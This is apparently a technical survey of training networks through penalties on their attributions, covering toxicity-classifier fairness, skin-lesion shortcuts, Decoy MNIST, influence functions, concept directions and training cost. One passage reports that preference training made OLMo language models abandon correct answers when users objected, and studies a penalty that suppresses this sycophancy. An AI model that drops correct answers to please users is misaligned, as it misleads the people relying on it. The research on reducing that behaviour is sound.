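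Garg and colleagues estimated how often this matters for logit pairing, which has the same aim. They compared an ordinary network with a strongly paired one on toxic comments with identity terms. The ordinary network caught 83 comments that the paired network missed, and in 27 of them the toxicity depended on which group the comment named. The paired network caught 20 that the ordinary network missed, and their toxicity did not depend on the group.

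The problem is more basic for hate speech, because most definitions require an attack on a protected group. "I can't stand Muslims" no longer meets the definition if you change "Muslims" to "Mondays". When Kennedy and colleagues removed all 25 group names from a word-counting classifier, its accuracy on news rose from 75.6% to 89.7%, but its F1 on Gab fell from 59.6% to 53.4%. This is a good reason to prefer their penalty, which lets a name contribute in combination with other words, to one that suppresses the name's contribution in every sentence.

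### Newer tests and current language models

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compared penalties based on several attribution methods, including gradients, attention and occlusion. They fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, and tested them on real comments that mention race, gender or religion. The penalties consistently narrowed the gaps between groups in false-negative rates. Other gaps narrowed for only some kinds of bias, mostly with little loss of accuracy. The researchers chose the penalty strength separately for each fairness measure, so a single model may not show all the improvements together.

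They also found that swapping identity terms, as the template tests do, can give a misleading picture of group errors. When they trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the racial terms swapped, the average change in its prediction when those terms were swapped fell from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points, but the gap in false-negative rates between comments mentioning Black and white people rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points. Real comments about two groups differ in more than the group's name, so a classifier can ignore the name and still miss more abuse of one group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) adds that a given confidence score should correspond to the same accuracy for every group, which equal error rates at one threshold do not guarantee.

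Low attributions to identity terms did not identify the fairest model either. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues ranked seven versions of each fine-tuned model, ordinary and debiased, by their attributions to identity terms on validation comments. No attribution method ranked them as reliably as swapping the terms in those comments and measuring the change in the output. They did not train any large language model with a penalty, and tested Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 only by prompting.

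Current language models seem to make a different mistake. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) prompted four of them in September 2026 to classify 421 templates, each filled in for the same seven groups. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 95% on the full benchmark. Differences between groups in false alarms largely disappeared when the wording was identical. But Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash missed hateful statements about women 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups.

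The models' stated reasons fit that pattern, though they may not reflect how the models reached their answers. Hy4 missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, it described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but cited protected-group status when the same words were about another group. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. A penalty that pushed the attribution to "women" to zero would probably not help either, because these errors occur when a model fails to treat the word as the name of a group.

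## Which other explanation methods can carry the penalty?

An explanation penalty does not have to use gradients. Kennedy and colleagues, for example, built their hate-speech penalty by blanking out words. Researchers have also tried explanations that score groups of pixels, a layer inside the network, or a training example's effect on the model. The newest explanations score concepts that the network represents internally.

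### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues wanted to penalize combinations of pixels as well as single ones, so they used contextual decomposition. The developer chooses a group of input features, and the method splits every layer's output into the sum of β, the part due to the group, and γ, the rest. The final layer's β is the group's attribution.

Suppose a layer has two units and two inputs, a patch with the value 1 and a lesion with the value 2. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. The weighted sum is easy to split because each input contributes its own term. To split the ReLU's output, the usual rule applies the ReLU to the patch's term alone and assigns the rest of the output to γ.

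| Unit | Patch's term | Lesion's term | Output | β (patch) | γ (rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 × patch + 1 × lesion | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B: −3 × patch + 2 × lesion | −3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In unit B, the patch has a β of zero even though it cancels most of the evidence from the lesion, because β describes what the group would produce by itself. In a network made only of layers like this one, without bias terms, β is exactly the output when every other input is zero. It doesn't measure how much the network relies on the patch. The two units add up to 5 with the patch and 6 without it, so the patch lowers the total by 1 even though its attribution is 2.

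If training then stops unit A from using the patch, the patch's attribution falls to zero, but the patch still lowers unit B from 4 to 1. The network can therefore still use the patch to classify lesions as benign if unit B sums evidence of malignancy.

The penalty adds up the differences between the attributions and their targets:

L = cross-entropy + λ Σᵢ Σ_S |β(xᵢ, S) − t(xᵢ, S)|

Here S runs over the feature groups the developer wants to constrain in example i, and t is each group's target, usually zero. The ordinary forward pass produces β, so training does not have to differentiate a gradient, although later researchers dispute how much time and memory this saves.

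A method that scores groups of pixels can penalize single pixels while leaving combinations unpenalized. Suppose two pixels, a and b, both equal 1. A network that computes ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) and one that computes ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a) both output 2. In the first network, each pixel has an attribution of 1. In the second, each pixel alone has an attribution of 0 and the pair has an attribution of 2, because the network responds only when both pixels are bright. A penalty on single pixels therefore favours the second network. In images, such a penalty can discourage reliance on colour, which a single pixel can show, while still allowing the network to use shape, which only a combination of pixels can show.

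### Skin lesions, coloured digits and film reviews

For the skin-cancer archive, Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by dividing each image into segments and selecting those whose colour differed substantially from light skin. They then trained only the last, fully connected layers of a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
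|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patch images dropped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Contextual decomposition gave the best results, but simply dropping the training images with patches achieved half of its gain in AUC on images without patches. The gradient penalty's poor score is weak evidence about the method, because memory limits restricted the researchers to batches of 16 images, higher learning rates made training crash, and they could not search widely for better settings.

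The archive has no malignant lesions with patches, so neither test set can show whether a patch would still cause a model to miss a cancer. Nauta and colleagues tested this by pasting patches into images of malignant lesions.

The penalized network, like the ordinary one, also learned to use rulers and similar measures in the images as a shortcut. In a rough count, about 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contained one.

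The coloured-digit experiment tests the penalty on single-pixel attributions. Each digit has its own colour in the training images, and the colours are inverted in the test images. An ordinary network scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so it was relying almost entirely on colour. Penalizing the attributions of randomly sampled single pixels raised accuracy to 31.0%. An input-gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%, and an expected-gradients penalty raised it to 10.0% only by making the network give the same answer for every image. A mask of irrelevant pixels could not have helped, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. The network trained with the single-pixel penalty still got most digits wrong, however, and converting the images to greyscale would remove the colour shortcut completely.

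Contextual decomposition had no advantage on Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut was a grey square in a corner. It scored 97.2%, compared with 97.8% for expected gradients, 99.0% for the input gradient and 60.1% without a penalty.

For text, Rieger and colleagues added misleading words to film reviews, trained an LSTM (a network that reads one word at a time) on them, and tested it on reviews without the misleading pattern.

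| Misleading words in training | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "text" in every positive review, "video" in every negative one | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "a" only in positive reviews, "the" only in negative ones | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" only in positive reviews, "he" only in negative ones | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The pronouns appeared in only about 2% of the training reviews, so the last row reports accuracy on test reviews that contain them. The penalty helped in all three cases, but the experiment included no other correction method.

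The same loss can also raise an attribution. COMPAS is a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not, an ordinary network wrongly labelled 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high risk. Hiding race from the network changed the rates only to 44% and 23%. Rieger and colleagues did the reverse of the identity-term penalties. They penalized the network for giving race and its interactions too little importance, which lowered the rates to 39% and 20%. Accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary network. They argue that a network that can use race can learn how the distributions of features such as age differ between the two groups.

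### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. In its basic form, it divides each unit's output among that unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions. In the layer above, unit A's output of 4 divides into 2 for the patch and 2 for the lesion, and unit B's output of 1 divides into −3 for the patch and 4 for the lesion. The patch's total is −1, which matches the effect of removing it.

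For ReLU networks without bias terms, this basic rule is equivalent to multiplying the input gradient by the input. A squared penalty on relevance in a masked region therefore penalizes the square of that product. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) applies this kind of training to transformers, where attention layers make relevance harder to divide, and reports that it makes them more robust.

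Grad-CAM explains an image network's prediction in terms of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer outputs many small maps, each recording where in the image one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the results and sets negative values to zero. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) replaces the input gradient in the 2017 loss with a rescaled version of the resulting heat map.

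In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) found that this penalty raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 78.9% to 97.4%. On a version with pictures of clothing instead of digits, accuracy was 78.6% with this penalty and 89.4% with the input-gradient penalty.

The difference may be due to the coarse heat map. With the usual 2 × 2 pooling, the last convolutional layer of the small network has 8 × 8 positions, each responding to a 14 × 14 area, a quarter of the image. A 4 × 4 square in the corner affects four of these positions, which also respond to part of the digit or garment, so penalizing them can suppress useful evidence along with the square.

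### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples changed or disappeared. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues turned this into a penalty in *Right for Better Reasons* (2021). According to Friedrich and colleagues, the paper uses a simplified influence function, which measures how changing a feature in a training example would change the parameter update that example produces. For each feature marked irrelevant, the penalty multiplies this influence by the input gradient and squares the product.

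Influence can be large before the model has started to use a feature. Suppose a model predicts wx and its loss is ½(wx − y)², with x and y both equal to 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is (wx − y)x, and the derivative of that with respect to x is 2wx − y. At w = 0, the input gradient is zero but the influence is −1, because training on the example would increase w and make the model start using the feature. The product in the penalty is zero there, so the penalty takes effect only when w begins to grow.

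This penalty reached 99.1% on Decoy MNIST, the highest score in the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues. However, they had to cap it to keep the gradients from exploding, and accuracy on skin lesions fell.

Earlier studies had found that influence estimates poorly predict how a model changes when it is retrained without an example. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) traced a basic part of this problem to an example's influence fading as training continues, which they illustrated with BERT and ResNet models. This undermines the claim that the penalty controls what the model learned from an example. It matters less for the penalty's immediate effect, because the simplified version uses derivatives at the current parameters and makes no prediction about retraining.

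### The methods on the same benchmark

Friedrich and colleagues compared these penalties on the same networks and data. The method in the last row of the table rewards Grad-CAM attribution on the relevant region instead of penalizing it elsewhere. All values are accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs. The two skin test sets contain the same malignant images, but in one all the benign images have patches and in the other none do.

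| Explanation in the penalty | Decoy MNIST | Decoy clothing | Skin, benign images without patches | Skin, benign images with patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 | 93.0 |
| Input gradient | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| Influence function | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 94.5 |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 92.3 |
| Grad-CAM, rewarded | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 | 92.8 |

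The same networks scored 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothing when they were trained on images without squares, so the input-gradient penalty, the oldest of the group, recovered essentially all the lost accuracy on both. The researchers chose λ for both datasets by accuracy on the test images, which they could not have done for an unknown shortcut. The reward did not help on the clothing images, where a network can highlight a shirt and still use the square.

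A control experiment raises doubts about contextual decomposition. Friedrich and colleagues moved the masks on Decoy MNIST to a small block at the top or bottom of the image, away from both the digit and the square. A penalty that works by making the network ignore the masked area should then make little difference. With the input gradient, the gain over no penalty fell from 19.9 percentage points to 3.3, well within the variation between runs. With contextual decomposition, the gain barely changed, from 18.2 points with correct masks to 17.8 with the moved ones.

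Contextual decomposition must therefore have helped in a way that did not depend on where the square was. The researchers used a λ of one million for it, compared with 10 for the input gradient, so even a tiny attribution in an empty part of the image could have constrained the whole network. Rieger and colleagues did not run this control, and a similar general effect could account for some of their gains too.

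Errors in the masks mattered less when the masks still covered part of the square. The input-gradient penalty gained 19.6 points with only half of each square marked, and it needed only a few dozen masked images to overcome the shortcut. It also corrected networks that had already trained for 50 epochs without a penalty, which contextual decomposition and influence functions failed to do.

### Why the skin-lesion results disagree

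In Rieger and colleagues' 2020 experiments on skin lesions, contextual decomposition beat the input gradient by 0.14 in AUC. In Friedrich and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the input gradient was ahead by 0.2 percentage points in accuracy. The results most likely differ because of how Rieger and colleagues trained their gradient-penalized network. They used a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousandth of the rate for their other networks. The network's AUC was well below the ordinary network's even on the full test set, as one would expect if it had learned too little about the lesions. Friedrich and colleagues used a different optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001, and their gradient-penalized network fitted every training image.

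The two studies also used different measures. A classifier that called every lesion benign would be about 80% accurate on images without patches, based on Nauta and colleagues' count of the archive. The influence-function penalty's 80.3% is about the same as that baseline, and accuracies near 88% are close enough to it that differences between methods are hard to see. AUC and F1 are more sensitive to how well a network detects cancers.

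The studies do agree that no penalty brought a large gain on images without patches. The best was contextual decomposition's 0.02 in AUC.

The two skin test sets used in 2022 also give some evidence about whether the networks relied on the patches. The ordinary network was 4.6 points more accurate when the benign images had patches, which Friedrich and colleagues take as a sign that it still used them. The gap grew to 6.1 points with the input-gradient penalty and shrank only to 3.9 with the Grad-CAM penalty. Benign lesions photographed with patches may be easier to classify for other reasons, so the gap may not reflect reliance alone, but it gives no sign that the penalties removed that reliance.

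The attributions changed much more. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the patch area received above-average attribution. With the Grad-CAM penalty, this share fell from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured with Grad-CAM, and from 63.6% to 34.7% when measured with LIME, which no penalty in the study used. The researchers consider the model's explanations improved, even though accuracy did not improve. They also noticed that, with the input-gradient penalty, the attributions now highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible shortcut that nobody had marked.

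### Choosing the regions that support a prediction

In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that gradients and Grad-CAM are too unreliable to guide training. Their method divides an image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that supports the model's prediction. It adds one region at a time, choosing the one that gives the set the highest score. The score comes from the model's outputs when only the selected regions are visible. The search stops when the model is more than 80% confident or the set contains 10 regions.

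The training loss includes two penalties. If the first region lies mostly outside the object a person marked, the deviation loss adds that region's score F. For each later region outside the object, the redundancy loss adds the amount by which that region raised the score, minus a small allowance. Suppose a patch of snow comes first with a score of 0.6, and a tree then raises the score by 0.15. With an allowance of 0.05, the two losses are 0.6 and 0.1. Chen and colleagues weighted each loss by 0.5, so together they would add 0.35 to the training loss. If the first region is on the marked object, the deviation loss is zero, even when the snow also affects the score.

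To save compute, training calculates the penalties only at every tenth step, and only for images that the model classifies correctly with more than 75% confidence. The table gives accuracy in percent on Saliency-Bench, a set of everyday photographs with outlined objects. For CLIP and the vision transformer, a related method called Grad-ECLIP replaces Grad-CAM.

| Network | Ordinary fine-tuning | Input-gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | Selected regions |
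|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| Vision transformer | 51.5 | 53.7 | 51.4 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 55.9 |

On a second dataset, ImageNet-S, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 0.05 percentage points for CLIP to 4.95 for the vision transformer. The most important region also fell on the object more often, but Chen and colleagues measured this with the same attribution method they had used in training. They did not test the networks on images in which a known shortcut no longer worked. The improvement in accuracy is evidence that the outlines helped, but it does not show what the networks stopped using.

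Chen and colleagues also tried the method on AgentCPM-GUI, a multimodal language model that operates a phone from screenshots. They collected 936 tasks that each require one tap, with a box around the correct button or icon. An attribution method for generated text identified the parts of the screenshot that supported the model's reasoning and its tap. The penalty raised the share of successful taps from 84.6% to 89.2%. All the success rates they report would fit a test set of 65 tasks, which would make the gain three taps. The labels already gave the tap location, so the boxes mainly added the extent of the target.

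### Penalizing a concept inside the network

A marked region poorly describes some unwanted influences, such as a language model's tendency to agree with the user. Fel and colleagues instead penalize attributions to a direction in the network's internal activity. To find the direction for the background in bird photographs, they show the network the same 64 birds against both land and water. They subtract the average activity for land from the average for water and scale the result to length 1.

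In what follows, z is the activity at the chosen layer, v is the direction, and a is the amount of the concept present, which is the component of z along v. The rest of the network computes a score s from z. Fel and colleagues consider several ways to measure how much s depends on the concept. They prove that the choice makes no real difference when s is linear (s = w·z + b), because the gradient is then w everywhere and every method gives a multiple of w·v.

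| Attribution to the concept | Value when s is linear | Average of its square |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient along v | w·v | (w·v)² |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients, or deleting the concept | a(w·v) | E[a²] (w·v)² |
| Adding noise ξ with variance σ² along v | ξ(w·v) | σ² (w·v)² |
| Swapping in another example's amount ã | (ã − a)(w·v) | 2 Var(a) (w·v)² |

All these penalties are zero exactly when w·v = 0, meaning the score doesn't depend on the concept direction v. If some w that meets this condition fits the labels as well as any other w, training with any of the penalties gives such a solution for every λ above zero. If removing the dependence on the concept lowers training accuracy, as in the skin data, the penalties still differ only by a constant factor, which a different λ cancels out.

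The proof assumes a linear score and fixed internal activity. In a nonlinear unit such as the tanh example, a gradient penalty can increase reliance while an integrated-gradients penalty reduces it.

For networks with fixed internal activity, the choice of direction mattered more than the choice of attribution. In one test, the background always matched the bird in the training photographs. The averaged direction gave about 90% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, while the direction from a linear classifier trained to detect the background gave about 80%. Such a classifier may use any pattern that helps it detect a water background, including patterns that do not describe how the activity changes when water appears.

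When training updated all of DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, the penalties raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. These are behavioural results, because the test birds appear against both backgrounds. They required recomputing the direction every 100 training steps, because when the direction was fixed, the network began to represent the background along a different one, where the penalty had no effect.

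The form of the attribution now also mattered. Gradient × input contains the factor a, so the network can lower the penalty by no longer representing the background. Under the plain gradient penalty, the network still represented the background but stopped using it.

Fel and colleagues used a language model to find the unwanted concept in chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung have a chest drain, and in the training images the drain was present whenever the disease was. An ordinary classifier scored 33.3% on the worst combination of disease and drain, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. The researchers used the language model to select features of the network's activity that seemed unrelated to the disease. Penalizing the resulting directions matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases, but each combination had 25 test patients, so one patient changes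 the score by four points.

The largest models in the study were OLMo language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Preference training had made them more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected, even though fewer than 1% of the training pairs visibly showed such agreement. A gradient × input penalty on the direction for this behaviour kept it near its level before this training, while the models still gained most of the ability that the training was meant to provide. Noise and swapping, which are equivalent to gradient × input for a linear score, did not achieve this. Fel and colleagues suspect that those methods need some trace of the behaviour in the training data, whereas gradient × input directly changes the direction of the parameter updates.

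## How is a model trained through its attributions, and what does it cost?

Ordinary training runs one backward pass per step. A penalty on input gradients requires two, because the loss contains a derivative that must itself be differentiated. This is Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation. Training can take two to three times as long with one input gradient per example, and up to 30 times as long with integrated gradients.

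### One training step

For the 2017 loss, a step goes as follows:

1. A forward pass computes the predictions and the cross-entropy for a batch of examples.
2. A first backward pass computes the input gradients. The program records this calculation as well as its result, because the result depends on the weights.
3. The program multiplies the input gradients by the mask, squares them, adds them up, and adds λ times the sum to the cross-entropy.
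4. A second backward pass differentiates the total with respect to the weights. It runs back through both the forward pass and the recorded first backward pass.
5. The optimizer updates the weights.

If the program doesn't record the calculation in step 2, the attributions enter the loss as fixed numbers. The reported loss still includes the penalty, but the penalty's gradient is zero, so the penalty doesn't affect the weights.

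For one example, write gⱼ for the derivative of the output f with respect to feature j, and Aⱼ for the mask's entry, which is 0 or 1. The penalty is Σⱼ (Aⱼgⱼ)², and its derivative with respect to a parameter θᵢ is:

∂Ω/∂θᵢ = Σⱼ (∂²f/∂θᵢ∂xⱼ) · uⱼ, where uⱼ = 2Aⱼgⱼ

Each term contains a mixed second derivative, which measures how a small change in a parameter alters the gradient on a feature. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of f. For the 2017 Decoy MNIST network, with 784 inputs and 41,090 parameters, it would have about 1.75 billion entries per image, including about 32 million distinct ones that mix a parameter with an input. Training needs only the product of this mixed part and the vector u, and that product has one number per parameter. To compute it without building the Hessian, the program holds u fixed, treats Σⱼ uⱼgⱼ as an ordinary output, and runs a backward pass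 from it.

### A worked example with one ReLU unit

For example, a unit with two inputs might compute z = v · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), with v = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.8. If x₂ is the marked feature and the unit is active (the sum inside the ReLU is positive), the input gradient on x₂ is v · w₂ = 1.2 and the penalty is 1.2² = 1.44. The vector u then has a single nonzero entry, 2 × 1.2 = 2.4.

| Parameter | Mixed second derivative with x₂ | Gradient of the penalty |
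|---|---|---|
| w₂ | v = 1.5 | 3.6 |
| v | w₂ = 0.8 | 1.92 |
| w₁ | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the penalty alone lowers w₂ to 0.764 and v to about 1.48. The attribution falls to 1.13 and the penalty to 1.28. Lowering v also weakens the unit's response to x₁, which nobody marked. If x₁ is useful, the cross-entropy gradient has to raise w₁ to restore that response.

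### Why the penalty ignores where a ReLU switches on

The zeros for w₁ and b reflect a general feature of ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the possible inputs into regions and computes a different linear function in each. w₁ and b help determine where the unit switches on, but they don't affect the penalized slope once it is on, so the penalty gives them no gradient. In a deeper ReLU network, a penalty on the slope of the raw score gives no gradient to any bias, and only weights on active paths from the marked features to the output can receive one.

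When the unit is off, the penalty and all its gradients are zero, even if a modest change in x₂ would switch the unit on. For example, suppose w₁x₁ + b = −1. The unit is off at x₂ = 1, but raising x₂ to 2 switches it on and raises the output from 0 to 0.9.

Ross and colleagues used ReLUs in 2017 but penalized gradients of log probabilities. Because the softmax that produces those probabilities is curved, w₁ and b do receive some gradient through the network's confidence. That gradient reflects how certain the prediction is but still does not account for where the ReLUs switch.

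Sampling several points along a line, as integrated and expected gradients do, doesn't solve the problem. Consider ReLU(x − 1) with an input of 2 and a reference of 0. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the exact attribution is 1. Changing the bias from −1 to −1.1 would lower it to 0.9, so the attribution depends on the bias. But the gradient with respect to the input is either 0 or 1 at each sampled point, and a tiny change in the bias leaves it the same. The program therefore calculates a gradient of zero for the bias and half the correct gradient for the weight, however many points it samples. Training can use the wrong gradient even when the sampled attributions are right on average. This need not ruin the method, since expected gradients restored accuracy on Decoy MNIST in a ReLU network.

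Smooth activations avoid these zeros. Softplus, log(1 + exp(s)), looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, so its slope changes gradually with the input s. If the unit in the example used Softplus and had a total input of 1, the attribution to x₂ would be 0.88 and the penalty's gradient for b would be 0.41. Training would then lower b as well, which weakens the unit's response to both features.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) note in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that replacing ReLUs with smooth activations can degrade performance, and that most initialization schemes and theory assume ReLUs. They also consider the benefit unclear for vision transformers, which already use GELU, a smooth activation.

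### Measured time and memory

Rieger and colleagues timed several penalties on Decoy MNIST in 2020, using a small convolutional network, batches of 64 images and one Titan X graphics processor (GPU).

| Penalty | Seconds per epoch | Peak GPU memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 0.027 |
| Input gradient | 11.2 | 0.046 |
| Expected gradients | 17.8 | 0.046 |
| Contextual decomposition | 17.1 | 0.068 |

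The input-gradient penalty made training take 2.4 times as long and use 1.7 times the memory. The extra memory holds intermediate results from the first backward pass for use in the second. Expected gradients took longer, probably because each attribution needs its own forward pass at a blend of two images, whereas the input gradient can reuse the forward pass used for the prediction. Rieger and colleagues warn that the ratios depend on the network and the batch size.

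Training with integrated gradients takes longer. Liu and Avci's toxicity classifier took 30 minutes to train on a V100 GPU with 50 integration steps and 6 minutes with 10. Even 6 minutes was six times as long as training without a penalty. The penalized classifier also reached its best performance in a later epoch than the ordinary one.

The 30 minutes did not include a full second backward pass, because Liu and Avci treated the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, as constants when they differentiated the penalty. They say that differentiating through the interpolation between reference and input would break the properties that integrated gradients guarantee, and that the second derivatives for the embedding table are slow to compute. The embeddings still changed, because training on the cross-entropy loss kept adjusting them to fit the rest of the network. This indirect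 effect was enough to move "gay" next to the padding token.

The extra computation is needed only during training, and the finished model has the same size and speed as one trained without a penalty. A developer can reduce this computation by applying the penalty only during a final round of fine-tuning, or only at some steps. If a penalized step takes 3.8 times as long as an ordinary one, penalizing every tenth step makes training take about 28% longer.

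### Removing bias terms to avoid the integral

Hesse and colleagues avoid the integral with X-Gradient, which multiplies each feature by its input gradient in a network without bias terms. With biases, this product can be wrong. For the unit z = 1.5 · ReLU(0.8x + b), the gradient at x = 2 is 1.2 whether b = 0 or b = −0.8, so gradient times input gives 2.4 in both cases. With b = 0, the output rises by 2.4 between x = 0 and x = 2, so the attribution is exact. With b = −0.8, the unit switches on only at x = 1, and the output rises by 1.2. Integrated gradients also gives 1.2, so gradient times input is twice the correct value.

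When a whole network has no biases, scaling the input by a positive number doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, so a single gradient is exact for that network too. For the same reason, the method avoids the incorrect training gradients described above.

The proof covers ReLUs, leaky ReLUs, and average and maximum pooling, but not GELU, whose output is not proportional to its input. Hesse and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 variant designed to train without normalization layers.

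Removing the biases from that network lowered its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet by 1.4 percentage points, the largest drop among the three networks tested, and raised its number of errors by about 19%. A network without biases also has to output zero for an all-zero input. Hesse and colleagues recommend checking first whether a given model can do without its biases.

In exchange, training becomes much faster. With ResNet-50, batches of two images and one A100 GPU, a training step with X-Gradient took 0.0086 seconds and used 4.21 GB of memory. A step with expected gradients, using 32 references, took 1.12 seconds and used 14.57 GB, which is about 130 times the computation time and 3.46 times the memory. At those speeds, one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take about 1.4 hours with X-Gradient and nearly eight days with expected gradients.

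Using 32 references may make this comparison less favourable to expected gradients than necessary. That number comes from the experiment on health records, whereas Erion and colleagues used one reference for images. The 32 references also account for a factor of only about 32, so the remaining factor of four probably comes from how the program handles them.

### Were expected gradients prohibitively slow?

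Rieger and colleagues left expected gradients out of their skin-cancer comparison because of "prohibitively slow training and large memory requirements". They claimed that contextual decomposition, which splits each layer's output during the forward pass, is often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than recent gradient-based methods.

Erion and colleagues replied in 2021 that the difference came from errors in the re-implementation of their method. Using the published code and skin images, they trained all of VGG16 with each penalty, in batches of four images, the most that contextual decomposition could fit on their RTX 2080 Ti GPU. Expected gradients with one reference trained faster and used less memory than contextual decomposition, and it needed nearly the same time and memory as the input-gradient penalty.

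The reply suggests different set-ups more than a coding error. Rieger and colleagues had frozen all but the last layers of VGG16. Contextual decomposition runs forwards, so they could compute its results for the frozen layers once and store them. A gradient method still has to run back through those layers to reach the pixels. Erion and colleagues also raise the possibility that Rieger and colleagues used too many references.

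The Decoy MNIST timings support their main point, even though the other group produced them. When training updated the whole network, expected gradients and contextual decomposition took almost the same time, and contextual decomposition used more memory. Contextual decomposition uses fewer computing resources when a developer fine-tunes a few final layers and penalizes one region per image. It is impractical for a prior that needs a separate attribution for every pixel, because each attribution takes another forward pass and a 32 × 32 image would need 1,024 of them.

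### Lower curvature without a second backward pass

Some penalties act on the curvature of the network's output, which is how quickly the input gradient changes as the input changes. Ghitu and colleagues based their objection to the 2017 loss on this curvature. An explicit curvature penalty adds second derivatives, or an approximation of them, to the loss.

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared this with implicit regularization, which adds nothing to the loss and instead uses a large learning rate, close to the point where training becomes unstable. Gradient descent then tends to settle where the loss is flat with respect to the weights, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, this also lowers the curvature with respect to the inputs. In their tests with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the explicit penalty required roughly four times as much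 computation as the implicit method but gave the highest accuracy.

The aim of these experiments was to stop small, deliberate changes to an image from altering its attributions. A large learning rate cannot replace a mask, because it doesn't identify which feature is a shortcut. It might make a masked penalty more reliable between training examples, but the experiments did not include one.

### Choosing λ when the validation data contain the shortcut

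If the shortcut also works in the validation set, choosing λ by validation accuracy favours a value too small to remove the shortcut. Liu and Avci nevertheless searched values from 1 to 100 million and chose one million by its F1 score on validation comments, which presumably had the same bias as the training comments. This worked because their penalty did not reduce accuracy on such comments. In the skin-cancer archive, where many benign lesions can be identified with certainty from the patch, the same procedure could select a model that still uses the patch.

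Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty term and the cross-entropy are about the same size. In their test, accuracy was highest when the two terms were similar at the start of training, and being off by a factor of ten made no significant difference. For example, a ten-class network that gives every class equal probability has a cross-entropy of 2.3. If its squared attributions on the marked features average 0.002 per image, the terms match at a λ of about 1,150, and values between roughly 115 and 11,500 should work.

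The λ that matches the terms depends on when the developer measures them. Once a network has learned the shortcut, its cross-entropy is low and its attributions to the marked features are large, so matching the terms then would give a much smaller λ.

A value of λ from one study is also a poor guide to the right value in another. Rescaling pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every input gradient by 255, so the squared penalty needs a λ about 65,000 times as large to have the same effect. Integrated and expected gradients aren't affected by this rescaling, because they multiply the gradient by the change in the feature.

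A tenfold change in λ is not always harmless. Erion and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with their smoothness prior, using values of λ a factor of ten apart, and the networks' accuracies were 92.5% and 85%. Another tenfold increase left accuracy no better than guessing. Their rule of limiting the loss of accuracy suits a smoothness prior, but if the validation data contains a shortcut, applying it could mean rejecting the right model, because a model that stops using the shortcut should lose accuracy on that data.

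When λ is too small, the penalty barely affects the total loss, and the predictions and the attributions to the marked features stay close to those of an unpenalized network. When λ is too large, the cross-entropy stops falling. In a ten-class problem with balanced classes, it stays near 2.3, and the network may give the same output for every input. A network with constant output has zero attribution everywhere, so a developer who chose λ only by the size of the penalty would select that network. A developer can set a limit on the penalty instead, but then has to choose the limit. The most direct way to check either choice is to measure accuracy on a few validation examples in which someone has removed or changed the shortcut.

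### Unstable training

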